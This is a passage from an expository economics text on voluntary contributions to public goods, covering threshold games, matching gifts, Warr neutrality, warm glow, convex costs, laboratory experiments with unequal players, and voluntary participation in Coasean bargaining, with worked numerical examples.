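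For the numbers 1 to 4, their recipe creates four agents, each with an endowment of 201,000 plus twice its number, which gives 201,002, 201,004, 201,006 and 201,008. Two extra agents hold 200,001 and 200,000, and the target is 602,012. The recipe sets the reward fractions so that every agent's floor is 802,011. The agent with 200,000 has a ceiling of 802,012, so if it gives, the total must be exactly 802,011.

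Two of the first four agents, together with both extra agents, raise 802,001 plus twice the sum of the two agents' numbers. This equals 802,011 only if those numbers add up to 5. The large constants ensure that any other group either falls short of the floor or raises so much that at least one member isn't needed. A successful equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the partition problem has a solution, so deciding whether the game has one is at least as hard as solving the partition problem.

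The difficulty in the pivotal participation game comes from mismatches between endowments and reward fractions, whereas in network games, such as those that *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games* (2023) classifies, it comes from the pattern of links.

The result is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' suggestion that large groups may struggle to cooperate, because the hard cases require endowments with many digits. If endowments are modest whole numbers, a computer can take each possible total, keep only the agents whose floor and ceiling allow that total, and list all the sums their endowments can make. This is quick for a few hundred households with up to a thousand dollars each. Groups have more serious problems when agents don't know each other's endowments or can't agree on who should give.

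### Two cases that are easy

It is easy to determine whether a successful equilibrium exists if every agent's reward covers its endowment as soon as the project reaches its target, meaning that eᵢ/mᵢ is at most T for everyone. The floor is then T for all agents, and the only remaining requirement is that every giver is pivotal. A successful equilibrium exists exactly when the endowments add up to at least T.

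We can find one by adding agents from the largest endowment to the smallest until the total reaches the target. The project would fall short without the last agent added, and every other giver holds at least as much, so they are all pivotal. Chen and colleagues add agents in any order, but this can include an agent who isn't needed. With a target of 10, adding agents with endowments of 1, 6 and 5, in that order, gives a total of 12, and the agent with 1 is superfluous.

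The other easy case is a project that always needs the same number of givers, because endowments are roughly equal and the target isn't close to a multiple of them. If everyone holds about 10 and the target is 35, for instance, any successful group without superfluous members has four. The search starts with the four agents with the largest endowments. If their total is below a giver's floor, that agent is permanently replaced by the one with the next largest endowment. This repeats until all four are satisfied or no replacements remain.

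Suppose the endowments are 11, 10, 10, 9 and 9. The agent with 11 has a reward fraction of 0.25 and the others have 0.3. The four largest endowments total 40, but the agent with 11 needs a total of 44, so it drops out. The other four raise 38, which is enough for all of them. An agent that drops out can be removed permanently because no later group of four will raise more than the current one, so the total will never be high enough for that agent.

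### Gifts from outside

A foundation that wants the project to succeed could add a fixed gift, g, to whatever the agents raise. The condition for each giver becomes

max(T, eᵢ/mᵢ) ≤ E + g < T + eᵢ.

In the example with the indispensable agent, a gift of 4 is enough. The three small agents together give 6, the total reaches 10, and each of them receives back the 2 it gave. The large agent keeps its 9 and also receives 5. The gift makes it worthwhile for the small agents to give, but all the benefit goes to the agent that refused.

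A gift can also end cooperation that was working. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three agents hold 4 each, the target is 9 and every reward fraction is 4/11, so each agent has a floor of 11 and a ceiling of 13. Without a gift, all three give and the total is 12. With a gift of 2, three givers would bring the total to 14, and any one of them could drop out without stopping the project. But two givers would bring the total to only 10, and their rewards would not cover their endowments, so nobody gives.

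| Outside gift | Givers in a successful equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 3 |
| 1 to just under 3 | no successful equilibrium |
| 3 to just under 5 | 2 |
| 5 to just under 7 | no successful equilibrium |
| 7 to just under 9 | 1 |
| 9 or more | 0, because the gift alone is enough |

A gift of 3 restores cooperation, but the total is then 11, less than the agents raised by themselves.

Finding the smallest gift that works is also hard. So is guaranteeing a gift within some multiple of the minimum, however large, because that would require determining whether the minimum is zero, which is the same NP-complete question. Chen and colleagues give a quick method whose gift never exceeds the largest endowment unless the minimum gift does. It treats each agent's floor as a possible final total and identifies the agents willing to give at that total. It then adds their endowments from largest to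 smallest, stops before the sum exceeds the total, and fills the remaining gap with the gift. If the next endowment would have pushed the sum over the total, the gap is smaller than that endowment. The method then chooses the plan with the smallest gift.

### Matching funds

Instead of a fixed gift, the foundation could add ρ for every unit that the agents give. The total becomes (1 + ρ)E, and the condition for each giver is

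max(T, eᵢ/mᵢ) ≤ (1 + ρ)E < T + (1 + ρ)eᵢ.

A match can replace any gift that works with the help of some givers, at the same cost. If a gift of g works with givers who raise E, the foundation can set ρ to g/E. It still pays g, the total is still E + g, and every giver's reward is unchanged. The ceiling is higher because an agent who withdraws also removes the match on its endowment. Agents who were pivotal with the gift are therefore still pivotal with the match, so the cheapest match never costs more than the cheapest gift of this kind.

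The match must not be too large. If (1 + ρ)mᵢ exceeds 1, an agent outside the group gets back more than it contributes, so it will join even though the project doesn't need its contribution. The foundation then has to match its endowment too. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that (1 + ρ)mᵢ is below 1 for every agent.

A match sometimes costs the foundation strictly less than a fixed gift. Suppose three agents hold 3 each, the target is 11, and every reward fraction is 0.2. Each agent needs the project to raise at least 15 to break even. With a fixed gift, a project that raises 15 would still have 12 if one agent left, which still meets the target. No agent will give, so the foundation has to pay the whole 11. If it instead adds 2 for every 3 that the agents give, it pays only 6, their 9 becomes 15, and each agent breaks even. An agent who leaves now reduces the total by 5, to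 10, and the project fails.

The match costs the foundation less than the gift but can leave the agents worse off. With the match, all three end with the 3 they started with. With a gift of 11, each keeps 3 and receives another 2.2. The project isn't worth its cost to these three agents, because each unit in it returns only 0.6 to them as a group. With six such agents, each unit would return 1.2. Three givers and the same match would still be an equilibrium, and the group's total, after subtracting what the foundation pays, would be 21, compared with 20.2 with the gift and 18 without the project.

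A match can also do harm. In the example with three agents holding 4 each, a match of one unit for every four given ends cooperation, just as the gift of 2 does.

#### Matching in fundraising

Fundraising experiments don't clearly favour matching. Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, wrote to supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada in British Columbia about an education programme that needed $5,000, and promised refunds if the campaign fell short. Each version of the letter went to 750 people. Supporters gave $1,620 when told that a donor had already committed $2,500, $1,235 when offered a dollar-for-dollar match on the first $2,500, and $1,375 when the letter mentioned neither. The difference between the gift and the match could be due to chance, and no version reached its target. Saboury, Krasteva and Palma (2022), in *The effect of seed money and matching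 gifts in fundraising*, also call the earlier experimental support for matching weak.

These donors could choose how much to give, so they could respond to a match by giving less. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* summarises field experiments with the Bavarian State Opera in which this happened. Matching attracted slightly more donors, but regular donors reduced their gifts, and the opera raised less than when it announced a large gift without matching donations. In an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, by contrast, matching raised giving by 37 per cent, perhaps because poorer donors respond more to price. Agents who must give everything or nothing can't make smaller contributions, so these results don't directly test Chen and colleagues' ranking, but they suggest that fundraisers shouldn't apply it to ordinary donations.

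### When only success matters

Unlike a museum, which improves with every collection it receives, the footbridge is no better with a fourth helper. For goods like the bridge, it makes more sense to assume that each agent receives a fixed benefit, vᵢ, whenever the project succeeds. Bolle's model does this and also allows contributions to differ in size.

With fixed benefits, a pivotal agent is willing to give if vᵢ is at least eᵢ, however much the others raise. The only check needed is whether the willing agents' endowments add up to at least the target. If they do, the largest-first procedure finds a successful equilibrium. It may not find the least wasteful one, because finding the group that overshoots the target by the least can be as hard as the partition problem. The easy case in which each agent's reward at the target is at least its endowment has the same pure equilibria as a game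 with fixed benefits and only willing agents.

An indispensable agent can still stay out if its fixed benefit is less than its endowment. But small and large givers are no longer separated. If all fifteen agents in that example received a fixed 5.25, both types would be willing to contribute, and two large agents and one small one could raise the 12 together.

Outside gifts also become safer, because a gift reduces what the agents have to raise without changing who is willing. A group that could succeed without the gift can still succeed with it, though perhaps with fewer givers. Matching is no longer cheaper than a gift as long as at least one agent is willing to give. Either way, the foundation has to cover only the difference between the target and what all the willing agents hold.

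## Unequal endowments and costs when agents choose how much to give

The owner of nine paintings had to give the museum the whole collection or nothing. People who give money can choose the amount, so when a neighbour gives generously, they can give slightly less instead of dropping out.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, set out the standard model. Each agent i has an endowment of wealth, wᵢ. It gives an amount gᵢ, which can be zero, and spends the rest on private consumption, xᵢ. Participating here means giving a positive amount. The gifts fund a public good, whose quantity, G, is their sum. An agent cares about xᵢ and G, but not about who paid for G.

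### How much each agent gives

Suppose Ada and Ben are buying gravel for the path. Ada can treat Ben's contribution as an addition to her own wealth, except that she can't spend it on herself. She divides the combined sum between private consumption and gravel. If she wants less gravel than Ben has already bought, she gives nothing.

Let each agent's utility be ln x + ln G, which weights the logs of private consumption and of the public good equally. An agent with this utility wants to split the combined sum in half. If the others give G₋ᵢ, the agent's preferred total is (wᵢ + G₋ᵢ)/2, and its best response is to give

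gᵢ = (wᵢ − G₋ᵢ)/2, or nothing if this is negative.

Each extra unit Ben gives therefore reduces Ada's gift by half a unit. If she has 12 and he has 18, she gives 2 and he gives 8, since (12 − 8)/2 = 2 and (18 − 2)/2 = 8. The table shows the results for other divisions of the same total wealth of 30.

| Wealth (Ada, Ben) | Gifts | Total given | Private consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 18 | 2, 8 | 10 | 10, 10 |
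| 15, 15 | 5, 5 | 10 | 10, 10 |
| 6, 24 | 0, 12 | 12 | 6, 12 |

Because of the even split, anyone who gives has private consumption equal to G. A contributor therefore gives wᵢ − G, and an agent whose wealth is G or less gives nothing. When Ada and Ben both give, this threshold is 10. With other preferences the threshold is a different function of G, but Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that when all agents have the same preferences, those above a single wealth level always contribute and those below it don't.

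The efficient total is 15. An agent with these preferences would give up x/G units of private consumption for one more unit of the good. At a total of 10, Ada and Ben would each give up 1, or 2 together, for the next unit, which takes only 1 unit of private consumption to provide. The Samuelson rule sets the sum of the amounts they would give up equal to the amount required, so (30 − G)/G = 1 and G = 15. Both agents rank outcomes by the product of x and G. If both had 15 and gave 7.5, the product would be 112.5 for each, compared with 100 in equilibrium.

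### Warr's neutrality result

Moving 3 from Ben to Ada raises her wealth from 12 to 15 and lowers his from 18 to 15. She gives 3 more and he gives 3 less, so the amount of gravel and each person's private consumption stay the same. The economist Peter Warr proved in 1983 that this also holds for utility functions that aren't logarithmic, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the result. Redistribution among contributors has no effect as long as each loses less than they were giving.

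The proof adds up the contributors' best responses. In the log case, each contributor's wealth plus the others' gifts equals 2G. Summing over m contributors, with total wealth W, gives W + (m − 1)G = 2mG, so

G = W/(m + 1).

Only the sum of the individual wealth levels matters. For other preferences, Faias and colleagues replace 2G with the combined sum at which each contributor would choose a total of G. This requires the good to be *normal*, meaning that agents want more of it when they have more to spend. The same assumption ensures that the game has only one equilibrium, so the agents can't end up in a different one after the transfer.

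So if two parents both spend money on their children, it makes no difference which of them receives an extra payment. A tax can also leave the total unchanged. If the government takes 1 each from Ada and Ben, who have 12 and 18, and buys 2 units of gravel, each gives 1 less and the total remains 10.

Neutrality fails when a transfer takes more from a contributor than she was giving. Suppose we take 6 from Ada when she has 12 and give it to Ben. She stops giving her 2, and the other 4 comes out of her private consumption. Ben replaces her 2 and spends half of the other 4 on gravel, so the total rises from 10 to 12. In the formula, m falls from 2 to 1 and W is now only Ben's 24.

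#### When inequality helps

The path improves when wealth becomes more unequal because Ben's extra gift comes from money that Ada was spending on herself, and he can no longer count on her to contribute. Faias and colleagues report that Itaya, de Meza and Myles proved in 1997 that an equal distribution never maximizes social welfare in this model. Ada and Ben's combined utility is highest when she has 7.5 and he has 22.5.

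Ada is worse off in that case, since the product of her consumption and the total falls from 100 to 84. Redistribution cannot raise the sum any further while giving stays voluntary, but the sum would be higher if a government could require each of them to pay 7.5 out of equal wealth.

With more agents, a transfer to the rich can benefit everybody, as Cornes and Sandler showed in 2000. Suppose one household has 20 and three others have 8 each. The rich household gives 10, and the others give nothing because their wealth is below 10. If each of the three transfers 1 to the rich household, it has 23 and gives 11.5. The others' product rises slightly, from 8 × 10 = 80 to 7 × 11.5 = 80.5, and the rich household gains much more. None of the three would make the transfer alone, because it would add only half a unit of gravel. Such transfers therefore need collective action, although one that benefits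 everyone is easier to find when there are more non-contributors.

### Large groups and warm glow

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that the model's predictions become implausible in a large population. Suppose all agents have the same preferences and differ only in wealth. Each contributor gives all its wealth above the minimum at which agents contribute. If a fixed share of the population were well above that minimum, total giving would grow with the population. But more giving by others raises the minimum, so poorer contributors drop out. As the population grows, the minimum rises towards the wealth of the richest agent, and the share who contribute falls to zero.

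The log example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the agents' wealth is evenly spaced between 0 and 100:

| Agents | Contributors | Share who contribute | Total given | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 64 | 250 |
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 87 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% | 96 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 99 | 250,000 |

Ten thousand households together give about as much as the richest one owns. This is an extreme version of Olson's claim that a group's largest members end up paying for the small ones, who make up almost all of a large group.

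Andreoni concluded that the model fails to match even the broadest facts about real charitable giving, and later named National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as organisations it is unlikely to describe. Bernheim (1986) had similarly concluded that it is untenable to assume people care about their own gifts only for what they add to the total, because of what that assumption implies.

One such implication is that neutrality extends beyond a single good. Suppose Ada gives only to the path, Ben gives only to a library, and their neighbour Cleo gives to both. If we move 1 from Ada to Ben, Ada gives 1 less to the path, Ben gives 1 more to the library, and Cleo switches 1 from the library to the path. Each person's private consumption and the total given to each good stay the same. In a country where chains of overlapping donations link most people, hardly any redistribution would change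 these amounts.

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, proposed that people also get something from the act of giving, such as relief from guilt or social pressure, or a "warm glow". We can represent this by adding 0.1 × ln g to each agent's utility, where g is its own gift. In a very large group, one gift hardly changes G, so an agent chooses g to maximize ln(w − g) + 0.1 ln g, which means giving one-eleventh of its wealth. Every agent now contributes, whatever its wealth and however large the group. Government spending also no longer replaces private giving one for one. If a tax takes 1 from an agent to buy more of the good, the agent's gift falls by only about 0.09.

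This fits real charities much better, but assuming a taste for giving can explain any gift, so the motive needs separate evidence. The experiment in *Let George Do It* distinguishes people who want to do a good deed themselves, people who will do it only if nobody else does, and people who would rather leave it undone than do it. Only the first motive is a warm glow. A significant minority had it, which could explain why Wikipedia, Linux and blood banks find so many contributors. The willing volunteers in the teams of 300 may have had the same motive.

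### When a unit costs some agents more

So far a load of gravel has cost everyone the same. Now suppose Ada owns a truck and pays 2 per load, while Ben pays 3 and Cleo pays 4. All three have ample wealth, and each values the path at 12 × ln G, measured in money.

When the total is G loads, one more is worth 12/G to each of them. Ada buys 6 loads, the point at which this value equals her cost of 2. Ben would stop at a total of 4 and Cleo at 3, so neither adds any to Ada's 6. Only the agent with the lowest unit cost gives. One more load is worth 36/G to the three of them together, which equals Ada's cost at 18 loads, so the efficient total is 18 and Ada should buy all of it.

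If Ada's truck breaks down and her cost rises to 5, she would stop at 2.4 loads, so Ben takes over and buys 4. Any cost above 3 would have the same effect, since the total then depends on Ben's cost, not hers. The breakdown benefits Ada. Before it, she spent 12 for a benefit of 21.5, a net gain of 9.5. Now she gets a benefit of 16.6 at no cost. If her neighbours couldn't observe her costs, she would have a good reason to exaggerate them.

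#### Paying the cheaper contributor

Unequal unit costs also break neutrality. Suppose Ada and Ben again have utility ln x + ln G, but a unit of the good costs Ada 1 and Ben 2. If Ada has wealth of 12 and Ben has 24, each buys 4 units.

| Wealth (Ada, Ben) | Units bought | Total | Private consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 24 | 4, 4 | 8 | 8, 16 |
| 18, 18 | 9, 0 | 9 | 9, 18 |

If Ben gives Ada 6, she buys 9 units and he stops buying. He gives up 6 but saves the 8 he was spending on the path, so he has 2 more to spend on himself and a better path. Ada is better off too. In general, when both agents contribute, the total provided depends on each agent's wealth divided by its unit cost, so moving money to the agent with the lower cost raises the total. Once Ben has stopped contributing, further transfers still raise the total but make him worse off.

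A transfer raises provision only if the recipient spends some of it on the good. When Ada had ample wealth and valued the path at 12 × ln G, she was already buying all the gravel she wanted at 2 a load, so a cash gift would not have led her to buy more.

In that case Ada's neighbours could lower her price instead. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Varian (1994) in which two contributors both gain by subsidising each other's gifts. Suppose Ben and Cleo each pay two-thirds of a unit of money towards every load that Ada buys. This lowers her own cost to two-thirds of a unit per load, and she buys the efficient 18 loads. All three spend 12 each and end with 22.7, compared with 9.5 for Ada and 21.5 for each of the others without the subsidy. Economists call this arrangement, in which everyone pays a personal price and wants the same quantity, a *Lindahl equilibrium*. The free-rider problem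 remains, because Ben would end with 26.4 if he withheld his subsidy while Cleo kept paying hers, so the neighbours need a binding agreement.

### When giving more gets harder

In the gravel example, Ada's sixth load costs her as much as her first, but many contributions become harder as they grow. Cheng, Deng and Ma (2025), in *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs*, give the example of a Wikipedia article, where adding basic facts is easy but checking them and adding depth takes research and expertise. Costs that rise at an increasing rate are *convex*.

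Suppose the three neighbours repair the path by hand. The benefit is still 12 × ln G, but Ada's marginal cost is now 2 times the amount she has already done, Ben's is 3 times his amount and Cleo's is 4 times hers. Doing g units therefore costs them g², 1.5g² and 2g² in total, respectively.

Each of them works until the cost of a little more work equals 12/G. The total is √13, or about 3.61, with Ada doing 1.66, Ben 1.11 and Cleo 0.83. All three take part, and those with lower costs do more. The efficient total is √39, or about 6.24, so the free-rider problem is now that everyone does too little.

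Changes in cost also have smoother effects. If Ada's multiplier rises from 2 to 5, she cuts her work to 0.78 instead of stopping. Ben and Cleo raise theirs slightly, to 1.30 and 0.98, and the total falls to 3.07.

*On non-monetary incentives for the provision of public goods* (Chessa and Loiseau, 2017) proves that this pattern holds whenever the benefit has diminishing returns and the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which everyone gives something. If the first bit had a noticeable cost, for example because Cleo had to take time off before she could start, she might still give nothing. The paper also shows that when another agent joins, nobody already in the group gives more, but total giving rises. With constant unit costs, a newcomer would raise the total only if their unit cost were lower than Ada's.

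Cheng and colleagues explain that when agents on a network have constant and equal unit costs, there is an equilibrium in which some agents supply the full amount, everyone else free-rides, and no two contributors are neighbours. Convex costs make such a sharp division of labour costly, because a contributor's last units of effort cost far more than a free-rider's first units would.

#### A minimum contribution

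Since everyone gives a little, an organiser might try to get larger contributions by refusing small ones. Under Chessa and Loiseau's proposal, each agent may give nothing or any amount at or above a minimum. Nobody pays a fine or receives a subsidy. A voluntary medical survey works like this if participants must answer every question.

The rule works because Cleo would rather do more than she wanted than do nothing at all. For the three neighbours, different minimums lead to these equilibria:

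| Minimum | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.08 | 1 | 3.70 |
| 1.4 | 1.42 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.22 |
| 1.6 | 1.78 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.38 |

With a minimum of 1.4, Ben and Cleo both do exactly the minimum, and the total is 17 per cent higher than without the rule. With a minimum of 1.6, the required work would cost Cleo 5.1, but staying home would reduce her benefit by at most 4.9. She therefore stays home, and the total is lower than it would be without the rule.

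Between these two minimums, the neighbours could end up in either situation. At 1.5, all three doing 1.5 is an equilibrium, and so is Cleo staying at home while the others carry on. Chessa and Loiseau use the potential function to choose between such equilibria, as Myatt and Wallace did for teams at the stream. At 1.5 the potential is higher when all three take part, but above about 1.54 it is higher when Cleo stays out. They advise setting the minimum just below that point. An organiser who doesn't know people's costs would do well to leave a margin, since a minimum that is slightly too high does more damage than one that is slightly too low.

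The rule can make some people worse off even when it works. A minimum of 1.4 raises the sum of the three payoffs from 40.2 to 43.0 but lowers Cleo's from 14.0 to 13.4. She still chooses to take part, but she would have preferred no minimum. Chessa and Loiseau care mainly about total contributions, which makes sense for medical research that will also benefit future patients. In their main application, people decide how precisely to reveal personal data to a researcher, and they give up some privacy when they reveal more precise data.

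The remedy also becomes weaker as groups grow. With identical agents, the highest minimum contribution that keeps everyone participating falls towards zero, because one person's withdrawal makes little difference in a large group. Chessa and Loiseau left experimental tests for later work.

### Experiments with unequal players

Laboratory studies have mostly varied endowments and productivity in the linear game. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) recruited 436 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair had 100 tokens per round, split either 50–50 or 75–25. The experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity and divided the result equally between the two. Either both players had a productivity of 1.6, or one had 1.9 and the other 1.3. Each contributed token therefore returned between 0.65 and 0.95 tokens to its contributor,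 so a selfish player would give nothing if the game lasted only one round.

The pairs played at least 20 rounds, and after that each round had a 50 per cent chance of being the last. Everyone knew both players' endowments and productivities. In the table, the surplus is the percentage by which the pair's payoffs exceeded its endowments.

| Endowments | Productivities | Each player's payoff if both give everything | Share contributed | Surplus |
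|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 80 | 72% | 43% |
| 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 80 | 49% | 29% |
| 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 80 | 73% | 44% |
| 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 87.5 | 74% | 55% |
| 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 72.5 | 46% | 23% |

Unequal endowments reduced giving when the players were equally productive or when the less productive player was richer. When the more productive player was richer, giving stayed as high as with equal endowments and the surplus was the largest of all.

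The payoffs from full cooperation explain much of this. A player with 75 tokens and a productivity of 1.3 would end with 72.5 if both gave everything, so she would rather that neither gave anything. With a productivity of 1.9, she would end with 87.5 and has something to protect. Hauser and colleagues express this as a condition for cooperation to last when a player who defects loses the partner's help for good. If δ is the chance of another round and rᵢ is player i's productivity, both players must satisfy

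δrⱼeⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − rᵢ/2)eᵢ.

The left-hand side reflects the future help player i would lose, and the right-hand side is what i saves by keeping its endowment this round. For the rich but less productive player, the right-hand side is 26.25 and the left-hand side can never exceed 23.75, so no threat by the poorer partner can keep that player contributing everything. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player gets about 69 of the 100 tokens. Too much inequality always makes cooperation impossible, because a partner with almost nothing has too little help to withhold.

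The surplus was 55 per cent when the productive player held 75 tokens, but players gave practically the same share of their endowments as when both held 50. The surplus was higher because more of the tokens came from the player whose tokens were worth more, as in the example where Ben handed money to Ada. The drop to 46 per cent when the less productive player was richer is stronger evidence about behaviour. In 12 per cent of rounds in that condition, the poorer player gave all 25 of her tokens and the richer one also gave 25, a third of what he had.

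These experiments don't test Warr's neutrality result. In his model, people give less when others give more, so a rich contributor makes up for a poor one. In the linear game, a selfish player's best choice doesn't depend on what others give, and any giving has to come from reciprocity or generosity. A transfer between two equally productive players cut giving by almost a third in these experiments, but would leave total giving unchanged in Warr's model if both players were contributors.

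Wang, Hilbe and Zhang repeated the linear experiment in person with 550 students in Beijing. Each pair had 48 tokens, split 24–24 or 36–12, with the same productivities as before. Students gave about 70 per cent of their tokens when endowments were equal or when the more productive player was richer, and about 55 per cent when the less productive player was richer. Both players gave everything in 43.5 per cent of rounds when the more productive player was richer, and in 18.3 per cent when the less productive player was. Richer players generally gave more tokens than their partners but a smaller fraction of their endowments.

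In groups of four, the share of tokens that players contributed no longer differed much between conditions, but the surplus was again largest when the more productive players started with more tokens.

The advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues switched to a public good that required a minimum total contribution. In that version, each player received 20 tokens if the pair contributed at least half of the maximum possible. Pairs with unequal endowments succeeded less often, regardless of which player was more productive.

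The players' differing ideas of fairness may explain why. Suppose the endowments are 36 and 12, both players are equally productive, and the threshold is 24. The richer player might prefer that each give 12, which leaves her with 44 tokens after the reward and her partner with 20. The poorer player might prefer that each give half, 18 and 6, which leaves them with 38 and 26. Both plans are equilibria, but if each player follows their own preferred plan, they give 12 and 6 and miss the threshold. In pairs, these failures were most common in the first few rounds, before players had seen what their partners would do. In groups of four, unequal groups did badly throughout the game.

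## Signing up first and deciding afterwards

The pairs that missed their threshold might have done better by negotiating a contract before either player contributed. According to the Coase theorem, which economists derive from a 1960 article by Ronald Coase, agents who can negotiate freely and enforce their agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome.

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) objected that if agreements are truly voluntary, an agent can also decline to negotiate. They therefore studied a two-stage game. Each agent first decides independently whether to join the negotiations. Those who joined then decide whether to provide the good and how to share its cost. Agents who stayed out pay nothing and still enjoy whatever the others provide.

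### Six households and a pump

Suppose six households use a path that floods, and a pump that would keep it dry costs 25. A dry path is worth 10 to each household. Those who come to a meeting buy the pump if it is worth more to them together than it costs, and they split the bill equally. Three households are enough, because their combined benefit is 30. These are the payoffs to one household, depending on how many of the other five join:

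| Others who join | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.83 | 10 |

If exactly three households join, each pays 8.33 and gains 1.67. No member wants to leave, because the other two wouldn't buy the pump, and no other household wants to join, because a fourth member would pay 6.25 for a pump the group is buying anyway. There are twenty such equilibria, one for each possible group of three, and all are efficient. The pump costs 25 whoever pays for it, so the six households together gain 35.

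Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because one household can't make the purchase worthwhile by itself. One household joining is an equilibrium too, because a household that joins alone loses nothing, as in the threshold game with refunds.

In that game, the task determined how many participants were needed, whereas here the price does. In an efficient equilibrium, two households would attend the meeting if the pump cost 15, and five would attend if it cost 45. A more expensive project therefore has more participants, as long as it costs less than 60, the combined benefit to all six households.

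#### When nobody knows who will come

If the households can't settle in advance which three should join, we can again look for a symmetric equilibrium in which each joins with the same probability, p. Joining gains a household 1.67 if exactly two others join. It loses 6.25, 5 or 4.17 if three, four or five others do. The household is indifferent when

1.67 × 10p²(1 − p)³ = 6.25 × 10p³(1 − p)² + 5 × 5p⁴(1 − p) + 4.17 × p⁵.

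The solution is a p of about 0.195. Households that come to the meeting share the cost efficiently, but the chance that at least three come is only 9 per cent, so the group expects a gain of 3.2 instead of 35. Participation is low because a household that joins needlessly loses nearly four times as much as a pivotal one gains.

A larger group is less likely to buy the pump. If twelve households could use the same pump, each would have a 7 per cent chance of joining, and the group would buy the pump 5 per cent of the time. Dixit and Olson found in simulations that the probability of joining falls as the group grows.

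### What a small cost of meeting does

Dixit and Olson report outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but conclude that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. The pump example shows how such small costs can have this effect.

Suppose that going to the meeting takes an evening, which a household values at a small amount, t. A household now loses t if it goes and too few others turn up, so it has a definite reason to stay at home if it expects nobody else to come. In the symmetric case, a household is so rarely pivotal that its expected gain from joining, before subtracting t, is at most about 0.076, which is less than 1 per cent of the benefit. If t is above this maximum, the only symmetric equilibrium is for all six households to stay at home.

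Three households that already know they should be the ones to join would still go, since each gains 1.67. A small cost does more harm to arrangements that avoid choosing three. One such arrangement is to adjourn the meeting until all six households are present. If meetings are free and nobody minds waiting, a household gains nothing by staying away, because the others will wait for it.

The threat to wait for a missing household becomes hard to believe once each extra meeting costs something. If the pump costs 25 dollars, five households would pay 5 dollars each if they went ahead, and 4.17 dollars each if they waited for the sixth. They won't wait if another meeting costs each of them more than 0.83 dollars, so the sixth household can stay away. With a hundred households, waiting for the last one would save each of the others only a quarter of a cent, so almost any meeting cost would persuade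 them to go ahead without it. Every household would then prefer to be the one that is missing, and the problem of deciding who joins returns.

Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. In the pump example, requiring everyone to attend would be enough, because all six would then buy the pump and gain 5.83 each. With equal benefits and an equal split of the cost, nobody would be worse off than without a pump, unlike the reluctant members in a compulsory draw.

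### When the joiners also choose how much to provide

Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, studied goods that agents can buy in any quantity, such as gravel, unlike a pump, which is either there or not. They start from the many procedures, or *mechanisms*, that economists have designed to make self-interested agents provide the efficient amount. A *Lindahl mechanism* leads to a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each participant has a personal price. Most of this research assumed that everybody takes part.

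In their first example, each agent has utility α ln x + (1 − α) ln y, where x is private consumption, y is the amount of the public good, and α is the weight on private consumption. Suppose Ada has an endowment of 10 and a weight of 0.5, and Ben has an endowment of 20 and a weight of 0.7. If both join, Ada pays 5 and Ben pays 6 for 11 units of gravel. An agent who joins alone pays the same amount as when both join, but there is less gravel.

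| Who joins | Gravel | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 2.004 | 2.567 |
| Only Ben | 6 | 2.047 | 2.385 |
| Only Ada | 5 | 1.609 | 2.580 |

If Ben joins, Ada prefers to stay out, because she would rather have 10 for herself and 6 units of gravel than 5 for herself and 11 units of gravel. Ben likewise prefers to stay out if Ada joins. With this utility function, having no gravel is the worst outcome, so if one stays out, the other joins. The two pure equilibria therefore each have one participant and about half the efficient amount of gravel.

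Both agents are far better off in the Lindahl equilibrium than with no gravel. Economists call a mechanism *individually rational* if it passes that test. Saijo and Yamato set a stricter one, that each agent must do at least as well by joining as by staying out while everyone else joins. An outsider loses only the part of the good that its own payment would have added, so a mechanism can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

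#### How the cut-off falls

Consider the agent who would pay the least for the good in a group of n. If she joins, the amount provided rises by a factor of at most n/(n − 1), which adds at most (1 − α) ln(n/(n − 1)) to her utility. Her private consumption falls from her whole endowment to a fraction α of it, which reduces her utility by −α ln α. She stays out if the loss is greater than the gain, which is certain when α is above the value that solves

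−α ln α = (1 − α) ln(n/(n − 1)).

| Agents | Cut-off for α |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |

When all agents are identical, full participation is an equilibrium only if α is no higher than the cut-off. For this to hold in a group of a hundred, the agents would have to be willing to spend more than 99.8 per cent of their wealth on the public good. Saijo and Yamato see this as support for Olson's conjecture that larger groups are less likely to get their public goods.

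The cut-offs also show how many identical agents join when not all of them do. Suppose α is 0.1, so each participant gives 90 per cent of its endowment. This α is below the cut-off for four agents, 0.119, but above the cut-off for five, so four agents join in any group of five or more. In a group of a hundred, they provide gravel worth 3.6 endowments, while the efficient amount is 90.

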